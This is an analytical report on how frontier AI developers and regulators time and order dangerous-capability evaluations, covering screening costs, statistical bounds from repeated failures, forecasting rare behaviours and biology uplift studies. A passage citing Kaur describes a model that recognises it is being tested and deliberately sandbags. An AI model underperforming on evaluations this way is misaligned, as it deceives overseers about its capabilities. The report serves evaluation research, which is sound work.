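Anthropic's explanations for loosening its testing rules in 2024 mostly concern measurement. It found that the three-month interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it finished one round three days late and that the delay improved the quality of the evaluations. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, since a predefined test may miss an emerging risk or trigger an alarm too early.

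These are good reasons to distrust the sixfold figure, but weaker reasons to remove the fourfold trigger, which Anthropic kept in 2024 and dropped only in 2026. Even a rough threshold can require a company to look more closely, and version 2.2 already let the officer order an assessment in cases the threshold did not cover.

Anthropic's main argument for the larger changes of 2026 was that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

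The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before actually breaking the old commitments. In a companion post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the rewrite, thought the company had been wrong to make specific commitments and preferred ambitious goals that it could revise.

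Under the new policy, much depends on whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are convincing. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. One advantage of the new policy is that outsiders can dispute published arguments, as METR did, but their disagreement doesn't oblige Anthropic to run more tests or delay a model.

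The automated-research threshold is also hard to define precisely. A company meets it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a doubled pace means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded a case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

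Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Later events only partly fit this prediction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic didn't redefine the threshold to avoid this. But the requirement for external review applies when a *model* crosses the threshold, and Anthropic's newest released model had not, by the company's own uncertain assessment. The wording therefore leaves it unclear whether the announcement triggers a review.

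### Google DeepMind's safety margin

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching one. It sets the alert threshold for these tests at a score that indicates the model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Longer intervals between rounds therefore require a wider safety margin between the alert threshold and the critical level.

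Anthropic's old numbers were a fourfold increase in Effective Compute between tests and a sixfold margin between the alert and capability thresholds. A model that scored just below the alert threshold would still be below the capability threshold at the next test, by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). That remainder has to cover both measurement error and any gains from better elicitation. If new prompts and tools alone were equivalent to doubling Effective Compute, the model could cross the capability threshold between tests, since 4 × 2 is more than 6.

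In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It dropped these intervals in February 2025 and has since aimed to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, as well as any that might represent an exceptional increase in capability. It may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if rapid progress makes the margin inadequate. This is sensible if the company notices the acceleration in time, but outsiders no longer have a date by which to expect a test, and the framework gives no size for the margin.

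When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and plans a response. Some false alarms are normal because there is a margin. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews beyond public releases, so that it would conduct them before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research capabilities.

### Legal triggers, in force and proposed

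The European Union published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk combine frequent, lighter evaluations with less frequent full assessments.

Developers run the lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves and must justify them. The Code suggests basing them on time, stage of development, the compute used to train or run the model, user access, or "affordances", such as the tools a model can operate. If these evaluations, monitoring after release or reports of serious incidents give cause for concern, the developer must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

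A developer must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The developer must repeat the assessment when it has reason to believe that a material change has undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

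For their most capable models on the market, developers must also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model and its uses haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month.

The Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update and independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, or involve materially different risk scenarios. The developer must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk. The last two conditions make this a stronger argument than a benchmark comparison alone, although a developer can't account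 for a difference it hasn't noticed.

The Code requires a full assessment before a model reaches the market, but harm can begin earlier. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation, the first of which was risk assessment (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), his proposal would require an assessment at the start of training a new frontier model and again at the start of internal use. The first assessment would have to rely on forecasts and smaller models, since there would be no finished model to test.

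Amodei also wants developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, which would give researchers time to examine the model first. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Fourteen days is about the upper end of the Frontier Model Forum's estimate for evaluating a model near a threshold, but half the month that Anthropic allowed for a comprehensive assessment under version 2.2.

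### An example: more computing at the time of use

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Six weeks later, the developer wants to release an updated version that took only 2% more training compute but can use 50 times as much compute on each question, which lets it reason for longer and make more attempts. Suppose also that the update improves performance on dangerous tasks as much as using five times the original training compute would have.

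The following table shows how the rules apply to this release if the developer last published a Risk Report on the day it finished the full assessment.

| Rule | What could start new testing or analysis | When |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger based only on training compute | Nothing, because training compute has risen by just 2% | Never |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold gain in Effective Compute, or the six-month limit | At the preliminary assessment, or about four and a half months after release |
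| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A finding that the model is significantly more capable, or the next Risk Report | At release, or up to about four and a half months later |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | The three-month interval | About six weeks after release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular testing, or signs of an exceptional increase in capability | No fixed date |
| EU Code | A material change in capability from more computing at the time of use | Before release |

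The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't help decide whether to test the update. The original model was already above it, so the update doesn't change the model's legal status.

Under version 2.2, the outcome would depend on how Anthropic measured Effective Compute. Anthropic defined this metric by the performance of a pretrained model, one that hasn't yet been trained further to make it useful as an assistant, and planned to track it during pretraining. Measured this way, the update would show almost no gain. If evaluators ran the automated tests on the finished model with its new computing budget, they would find a fivefold gain and begin a comprehensive assessment. The six-month limit would trigger an assessment in either case, but only after months of public use. Version 3.4 is also unclear about whether a new setting on an existing model counts as deploying a "model" that needs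 its own analysis.

The EU Code addresses this case most directly, listing computing at the time of use both as a possible trigger point and as an example of a material change. But the developer decides whether the change is material. If the developer runs its lighter evaluations with the old computing budget, the scores will barely change, and the update may appear to qualify as "similarly safe".

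## What probability and cost imply for order and stopping

The published plans all put cheap tests first. That order saves money only if a cheap test's result can change what evaluators do next. If a developer will run a full assessment before a flagship launch regardless of the screening result, a screening test saves no money, though it may show the experts where to concentrate. Likewise, a developer that will apply its strictest safeguards in any case gains little from a later laboratory study of whether the model needs them.

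*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports that, in a diabetes dataset, a second stage of information about patients changed the recommended action for only 2 in 100. It treats this as a direct justification for stopping after the first stage, even if the second costs only a little. This reasoning applies only partly to AI models, because the two changed decisions might concern the two most dangerous models. Evaluators have to consider how much harm each wrong decision would do as well as how many decisions a test would change.

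A more expensive test should sometimes come first. Suppose either of two tests could clear a model by itself, as one clear failure does in the Frontier Model Forum's bottleneck assessment. Test A costs 1 unit and clears 20% of models, while test B costs 3 units and clears 75%. If the results are independent, starting with A costs an average of 3.4 units per model (1 + 0.8 × 3), while starting with B costs 3.25 (3 + 0.25 × 1). B should come first because it costs less per model cleared.

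### A worked example of screening

A screening test's sensitivity is the proportion it flags of the models that have the capability. Its specificity is the proportion it clears of the models that lack it.

Suppose a developer has 100 model versions, 5 of which have a dangerous capability, but doesn't know which. A screen costs 1 unit per model and a full assessment costs 50, so assessing every model fully would cost 5,000 units. For simplicity, assume the full assessment is always correct. If the developer first screens every model, using a screen with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, it flags on average 4.75 of the capable models (5 × 0.95) and 19 of the others (95 × 0.20), so about 24 models get the full assessment. The total cost is about 1,288 units, roughly a quarter of the cost of assessing every model fully, and the developer misses 0.25 capable models on average.

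Now suppose the sensitivity is only 0.70, perhaps because the evaluators used poor prompts. The cost barely falls, to 1,225 units, because most of the money goes on false alarms, and their number doesn't change. But the expected number of misses rises sixfold, to 1.5, which someone who looked only at the testing budget wouldn't notice.

A negative result from the weaker screen is also weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Before testing, each model has a 5% chance of being capable. A negative result lowers that chance to about 0.3% with the better screen, but only to about 1.9% with the weaker one.

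The last two rows of the table show what happens if the developer keeps the better screen but raises or lowers the trigger. The sensitivities and specificities in these rows are also invented.

| Screen | Models sent forward | Total cost | Capable models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80 | 23.75 | 1,287.5 | 0.25 |
| Poor elicitation: 0.70 and 0.80 | 22.5 | 1,225 | 1.5 |
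| Higher trigger: 0.70 and 0.95 | 8.25 | 512.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower trigger: 0.99 and 0.60 | 42.95 | 2,247.5 | 0.05 |

Raising the trigger saves 775 units but misses another 1.25 capable models, or 620 units saved per additional miss. This is worthwhile only if catching a dangerous model is worth less than about 12 full assessments. Lowering the trigger uses 960 more units and catches another 0.2 capable models, or 4,800 units per additional model caught.

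For dangerous capabilities, catching one more capable model may be worth 4,800 units. Suppose a unit is $10,000 and each missed model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, which is towards the low end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The expected damage from a miss is then $200 million, or 20,000 units. That would justify the lower trigger but not full assessments for every model, which would cost about 55,000 units for each capable model caught beyond those the lower trigger catches. The 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that finding the capability would prevent the harm. If the chance were 1 in 300, the expected damage from a miss would be about 67,000 units, and full assessments for every model would be worth the money.

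Evaluators set triggers low because a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, applies the same reasoning to uplift studies. It recommends enough participants to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also recommends lenient corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, since strict ones can hide real risks.

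With a low trigger, most alarms are false. Only about one in nine of the models sent forward is capable, compared with one in five with the original screen.

### When two tests share a weakness

In the example, models that the screen clears never get the full assessment, so it can't correct the screen's misses. A developer could give those models a second screening test. If both tests have a sensitivity of 0.70 and their errors are independent, together they miss 9% of capable models (0.3 × 0.3), and the expected number of misses falls from 1.5 to 0.45.

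But suppose both tests use the same harness, which lacks a tool that one in five capable models needs to show what it can do. Both tests will miss those models. For each test to have an overall sensitivity of 0.70, it must catch 87.5% of the rest. Together, the two tests miss 21% of capable models (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²), or about 1.06 of the five. The second test costs as much as before but prevents less than half as many misses. A second test with a different harness, an independent team or a fine-tuned version of the model would probably help more than a repeat.

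The same problem applies to sandbagging. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that recognises it is being tested and follows a single strategy. Every result then depends on that strategy, so the evidence doesn't add up as it would from independent tests. Running more tests can't reveal more about the model than the strategy allows.

### What a run of failures can show

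Evaluators often have nothing to report but failures: the model attempted a task many times and never succeeded. The rule of three shows how much they can conclude from this. Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

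When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* failures would have had less than a 5% chance. After 300 failures, the upper bound is about 1%. Kaur, who credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives the exact requirement for a 1% bound as 299 prompts. The approximation is less accurate for small samples. After 10 failures, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

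The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, that they represent the use evaluators care about, and that the grader recognises every success. Each assumption can easily fail. Suppose evaluators run 30 tasks 10 times each, and the model either always or never succeeds at each task. Only 30 of the 300 attempts are independent, so the bound is about 10%. If the grader notices only half of the successes, the bound doubles. The rule also requires evaluators to count every relevant attempt, so it no longer holds if they dismiss a success as a fluke and start again.

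Even a correct upper bound on a model's success rate can be less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try many times. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bound the rate at one in a million, evaluators would need about three million attempts with no successes.

The rule also applies to checks on the screen itself. If a developer fully assesses 10 randomly chosen models that the screen cleared and finds none capable, up to about 26% of the cleared models could still be capable. A few spot checks therefore can't confirm that a screen is good, though they can reveal a very bad one.

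A clean result is stronger evidence when the behaviour would otherwise be more common. Kaur compares two possible rates, one half the other, for a benchmark of 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is substantial evidence for that rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is only about 1.3. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

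Changing the elicitation method may be more useful than making more attempts. Kaur considers a procedure that elicits harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. By Kaur's calculation, one run that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with a harm rate of 0.1%. The difference between the two rates matters, because a procedure that elicits harm 90% of the time from both kinds of model doesn't help distinguish them.

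### How detection lags behind capability

The screening example treats a capability as present or absent, but capabilities grow. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how well testing keeps up. They place danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The model has three main variables:

- *y* is the true level of danger, which rises over time.
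- *r* is the rate at which tests detect danger at a given level. The researchers call it test sensitivity, but it is a rate per unit of danger, not a proportion of models as in the screening example.
- *ŷ* is the highest level of danger that the tests have detected.

The model excludes false alarms, so *ŷ* can only equal or underestimate the true level. If *r* is constant, the probability that the tests haven't yet detected the crossing of a threshold *y\** is

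exp(−*r* × (*y* − *y\**))

When the true level is two units above the threshold, for example, the chance that nobody has noticed is 37% (e⁻¹) at a detection rate of 0.5 and about 2% (e⁻⁴) at a rate of 2. The average gap between the detected and the true level settles at 1/*r*, where *r* is the detection rate.

In the basic simulations, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Their results match rates of 2 and 0.5. When the tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the better set takes an average of 0.5 time steps after the crossing and the worse set takes 1.5. The worse set has a little under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

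These results depend on testing equally well at every level. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing is about 10% for the better set and 40% for the worse. If the threshold is also above level 6, good tests of moderate danger help little, and both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Concentrating on the hardest tests doesn't solve the problem either. If the detection rate is low until level 6 and high afterwards, evaluators may still notice that the model has passed the threshold, but about one time step later than with consistent testing. Until then, they have a poor idea of how fast danger is rising and may cut the budget because everything seems fine. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more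 severe dangers.

In a further simulation, competition between developers reduces investment in new tests. The early tests track danger well until models outgrow them, and the estimate then falls far behind the actual danger just after the threshold. Tests that worked well on past models could therefore give false confidence about the next one.

The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they don't estimate *r* for any real set of tests, so the figures illustrate how detection can fail but don't show how often it does. The model also assumes that new tests give results independent of those from old tests at the same level. If the new and old tests share a harness, the real lag could be longer. In principle, a developer could still use an estimate of the lag to set its safety margin, since an alert threshold gives no warning if the model has already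 passed the capability threshold by the time tests detect that it crossed the alert threshold.

### Forecasting from small tests to large-scale use

An evaluation may use a thousand queries, while a released model may receive billions a day. By the rule of three, a thousand queries without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 400. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

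For each query, the researchers estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show the behaviour. A query that seems harmless after one attempt may still produce the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high those probabilities will go as the number of queries grows.

The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores tend to rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The method therefore fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries in the deployment.

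Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent halves, from −6 to −3, with a tenfold increase in queries. If this trend continues, the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 queries will be about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, and among 100,000 it will be about 18%. Yet a test of 1,000 queries with one response each could easily have found no instance of the behavior.

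Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores were normally distributed.

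Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is narrower than the probability of useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses and looked for a key word. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts can also help evaluators decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

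The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries and that attackers don't adapt. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. These are serious limits for a method intended for dangerous capabilities, because a determined attacker will look for unusual queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be much too low when a rare kind of query occurs in deployment but not in the test, because the line then describes only the other queries. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. The paper measured only the risk that a response would begin with an offensive word, but the reason for the error applies equally to more dangerous behaviour. Its solution is to train models so that the forecasts become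 more accurate.

Evaluators can also make the rare behaviour common during testing and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take responses from an unsafe version of a model and reweight them by how likely the original model was to produce them. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas with ordinary sampling evaluators would need about 30,000 clean responses to establish an upper bound that low. Each estimate applies to a single query, so evaluators still have to think of the right one.

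In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI run a new model on prompts like those it will receive from users, and find that the results help predict rates of misbehaviour after release. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this approach loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. A realistic sample of ordinary use will contain very few attempts to build a weapon.

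### Adaptive testing and stopping rules

Evaluators can often save effort by deciding what to test next as results come in. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, separates the choice of the next question from the decision to stop. In computerized adaptive testing, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and picks the question that will improve the estimate most. But the chosen questions may not represent the full benchmark, so evaluators have to correct the score.

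Stopping early creates a statistical problem because classical tests lose their error guarantees when evaluators look at the results partway through (Holmes and Walker, 2026, *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*). Incomplete results will sometimes look convincing by chance, and an evaluator who checks after every batch and stops at the first convincing result has many more opportunities to be fooled than one who checks once at the end.

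One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide the permitted risk of error among them. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies this method to model evaluation. Another is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) credits this idea to Kruschke and reports that it eliminates the bias from early checking, because a lucky result doesn't end the test.

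The UK AI Security Institute has built optstop, a tool that can end testing when the range of plausible scores is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that in nine trial settings of about 2,000 planned attempts each, optstop would have cut between 57% and 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

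These savings are less relevant to a capability that shows up rarely. By the rule of three, 60 consecutive failures bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 5%, yet a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 55% chance of failing 60 times in a row. Pilditch recognises this danger, so when measured performance falls below 1%, optstop by default requires a range five times narrower, which takes about 300 consecutive failures by the same rough calculation. Performance in the nine main settings was never low enough to activate this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

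Evaluators may also want to stop when they are no longer likely to find a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this that remains valid however often the evaluators check. For example, to test whether the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%, evaluators start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. They can stop if the score reaches 20. If the true chance is 10%, the score stays level on average, and if the chance is higher, the score falls on average. As a result, while the chance is 10% or more, the score has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching 20.

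In this simplified version, it takes 32 sessions in a row with nothing new, close to the 30 given by the rule of three. The real method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because a gambler who bet from the start would lose nearly everything on the early failures.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance of a new kind of failure was around 15%. Confirming with 95% confidence that it had fallen below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. Only 896 sessions needed a reliable label when an automated judge labeled the rest, but the total rose to 8,943 sessions.

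A 10% chance of a new failure is still high, and the method treats a minor bug and a catastrophe alike. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage. A developer can use their rule to judge when ordinary testing has stopped finding much that is new, but evaluators still need to search deliberately for rare and severe dangers.

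### Choosing tests after seeing the results

Evaluators who choose their tests after seeing some results can mislead themselves even if each test is sound. Suppose four tests each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and their errors are unrelated. A capable model has a 5% chance of going undetected on a given test, but a 19% chance of going undetected on at least one of the four. If the developer may decide afterwards which test counts, it can clear nearly four times as many capable models. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the chance rises from 30% to 76%. Choosing afterwards can also produce false alarms. If each of the four tests has a specificity of 0.80, someone looking for an alarming result has a 59% chance of finding one in a harmless model.

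AI experiments offer many such choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about using AI agents as subjects in behavioural research, notes that combining prompts, models and settings gives researchers far more options than they would have in a study of people. Running another combination costs almost nothing, so they can easily continue until they get the answer they want.

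Evaluators can limit this by registering the tests, the analysis and the meaning of each possible result before they begin, either publicly or with a trusted third party. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says developers should at least state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance. Bova and colleagues suggest registering which results evaluators would expect if their current estimate of danger were right, and which they would expect if it were too low.

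Registration is possible even for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a full protocol in March 2026, after trying it on 14 existing models, and specified which future models would qualify. The first qualifying model to appear served as the confirmatory test, and the paper labels its analyses of the next five as exploratory.

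Evaluators have several reasons for not fixing everything beforehand. A predefined test can miss a danger that emerges later, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for giving up predefined tests in 2024. Red teaming is especially hard to plan. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, points out that red teaming is often used to show that a behaviour is possible and to find unforeseen problems, rather than to measure anything. A published plan could also reveal dangerous methods, although *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in access-controlled repositories.

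Some newer statistical methods give auditors more freedom. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes one in which auditors place bets like those of the imaginary gambler. They can decide as they go which groups of cases to test and when to stop, and still limit the risk of a false alarm. But limiting that risk doesn't guarantee that they will find a real danger.

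Registering tests in advance matters most when a developer wants to declare a model safe. A model's success at an attack is real even if nobody planned the test, but the value of a result that suggests the model is safe depends on which tests the developer ran and which it chose to count. A developer could therefore register its triggers and the minimum effort for each test, and let evaluators add other tests. The added tests could widen the assessment but could not cancel a trigger the model had already reached. If a registered test turned out to be faulty, someone outside the team could decide whether to discard it.

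## Experiments on whether cheap tests predict costly ones

Every plan that puts cheap tests first assumes that a model's score on them helps predict its performance on expensive ones. *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposed checking this by correlating benchmark scores with the results of expert red teaming. Nobody appears to have published such a study. It would be costly because it needs results for many models, including weak ones that developers wouldn't normally pay experts to examine.

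The existing evidence is less direct. In biology, separate research groups have run written tests, a planning exercise and a laboratory trial, with different participants and some different models. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has given the same models both short tasks and a long simulated attack, which allows a cleaner comparison.

### Three levels of test in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 107 of them text-only and the rest with images. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Human experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a model can outscore them while getting three-quarters of those questions wrong.

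In April 2025, Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reported a study in which models did better than PhD-level virologists at solving laboratory problems. The models only answered questions and did no lab work, despite the headline. Developers already knew that such scores didn't establish whether a model was dangerous. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that models had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but judged that current models fell short of the thresholds for substantially elevated risk.

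AISI came closer to real use by measuring what people could write with a model's help. In that study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI grades AI-generated protocols on a 10-point scale, on which a score below five means an essential component is missing. It also had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check the scale.

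Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds. It would approximate a ratio of probabilities only if feasible protocols were very rare. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, or a 54% chance, so the AI group would be less than three times as likely to succeed.

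Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from AI. They randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

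The AI group used the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial comes close to directly testing whether models that score well on written tests help beginners with lab work.

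The main measure was completing the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. Across all participants, there was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any task. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further through the procedures. More of its members than of the internet group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

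Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce the chance of success, leave it unchanged or more than double it.

The trial's main weakness was its statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, for which 150 people would have given 90% power. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect and better evidence against a very large one. It is still far larger than earlier laboratory experiments, which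 Hong and colleagues note had ten or fewer participants. One of these was *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with OpenAI's o1.

### Why the biology results need not conflict

A person needs more than a protocol to succeed in the laboratory. Suppose 20% of people with the internet and 54% of those with AI have a workable plan, and one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out. Then 2% of the internet group and 5.4% of the AI group will finish. In groups the size of Hong's, that is between one and two people compared with about four. This difference is too small to detect reliably, so the laboratory trial would probably show no significant effect even though AI had greatly improved the planning.

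The two studies' uncertainty ranges also overlap slightly. If 6.6% of participants finish without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 25% finish with it, nearly four times the rate. The trial makes that unlikely, since the confidence interval for its main result ends at 2.6 times the rate. But the low end of AISI's interval, 2.8 times the odds, would mean that about 16% finish with AI. That is 2.5 times the rate, just within the trial's interval.

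Benchmark questions are also written by experts, who use technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter, or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. On a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones no more often than the internet group.

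Novices who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, the only task with enough successes to check whether low use explained the results. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models effectively may take more skill at prompting than a four-hour course provides.

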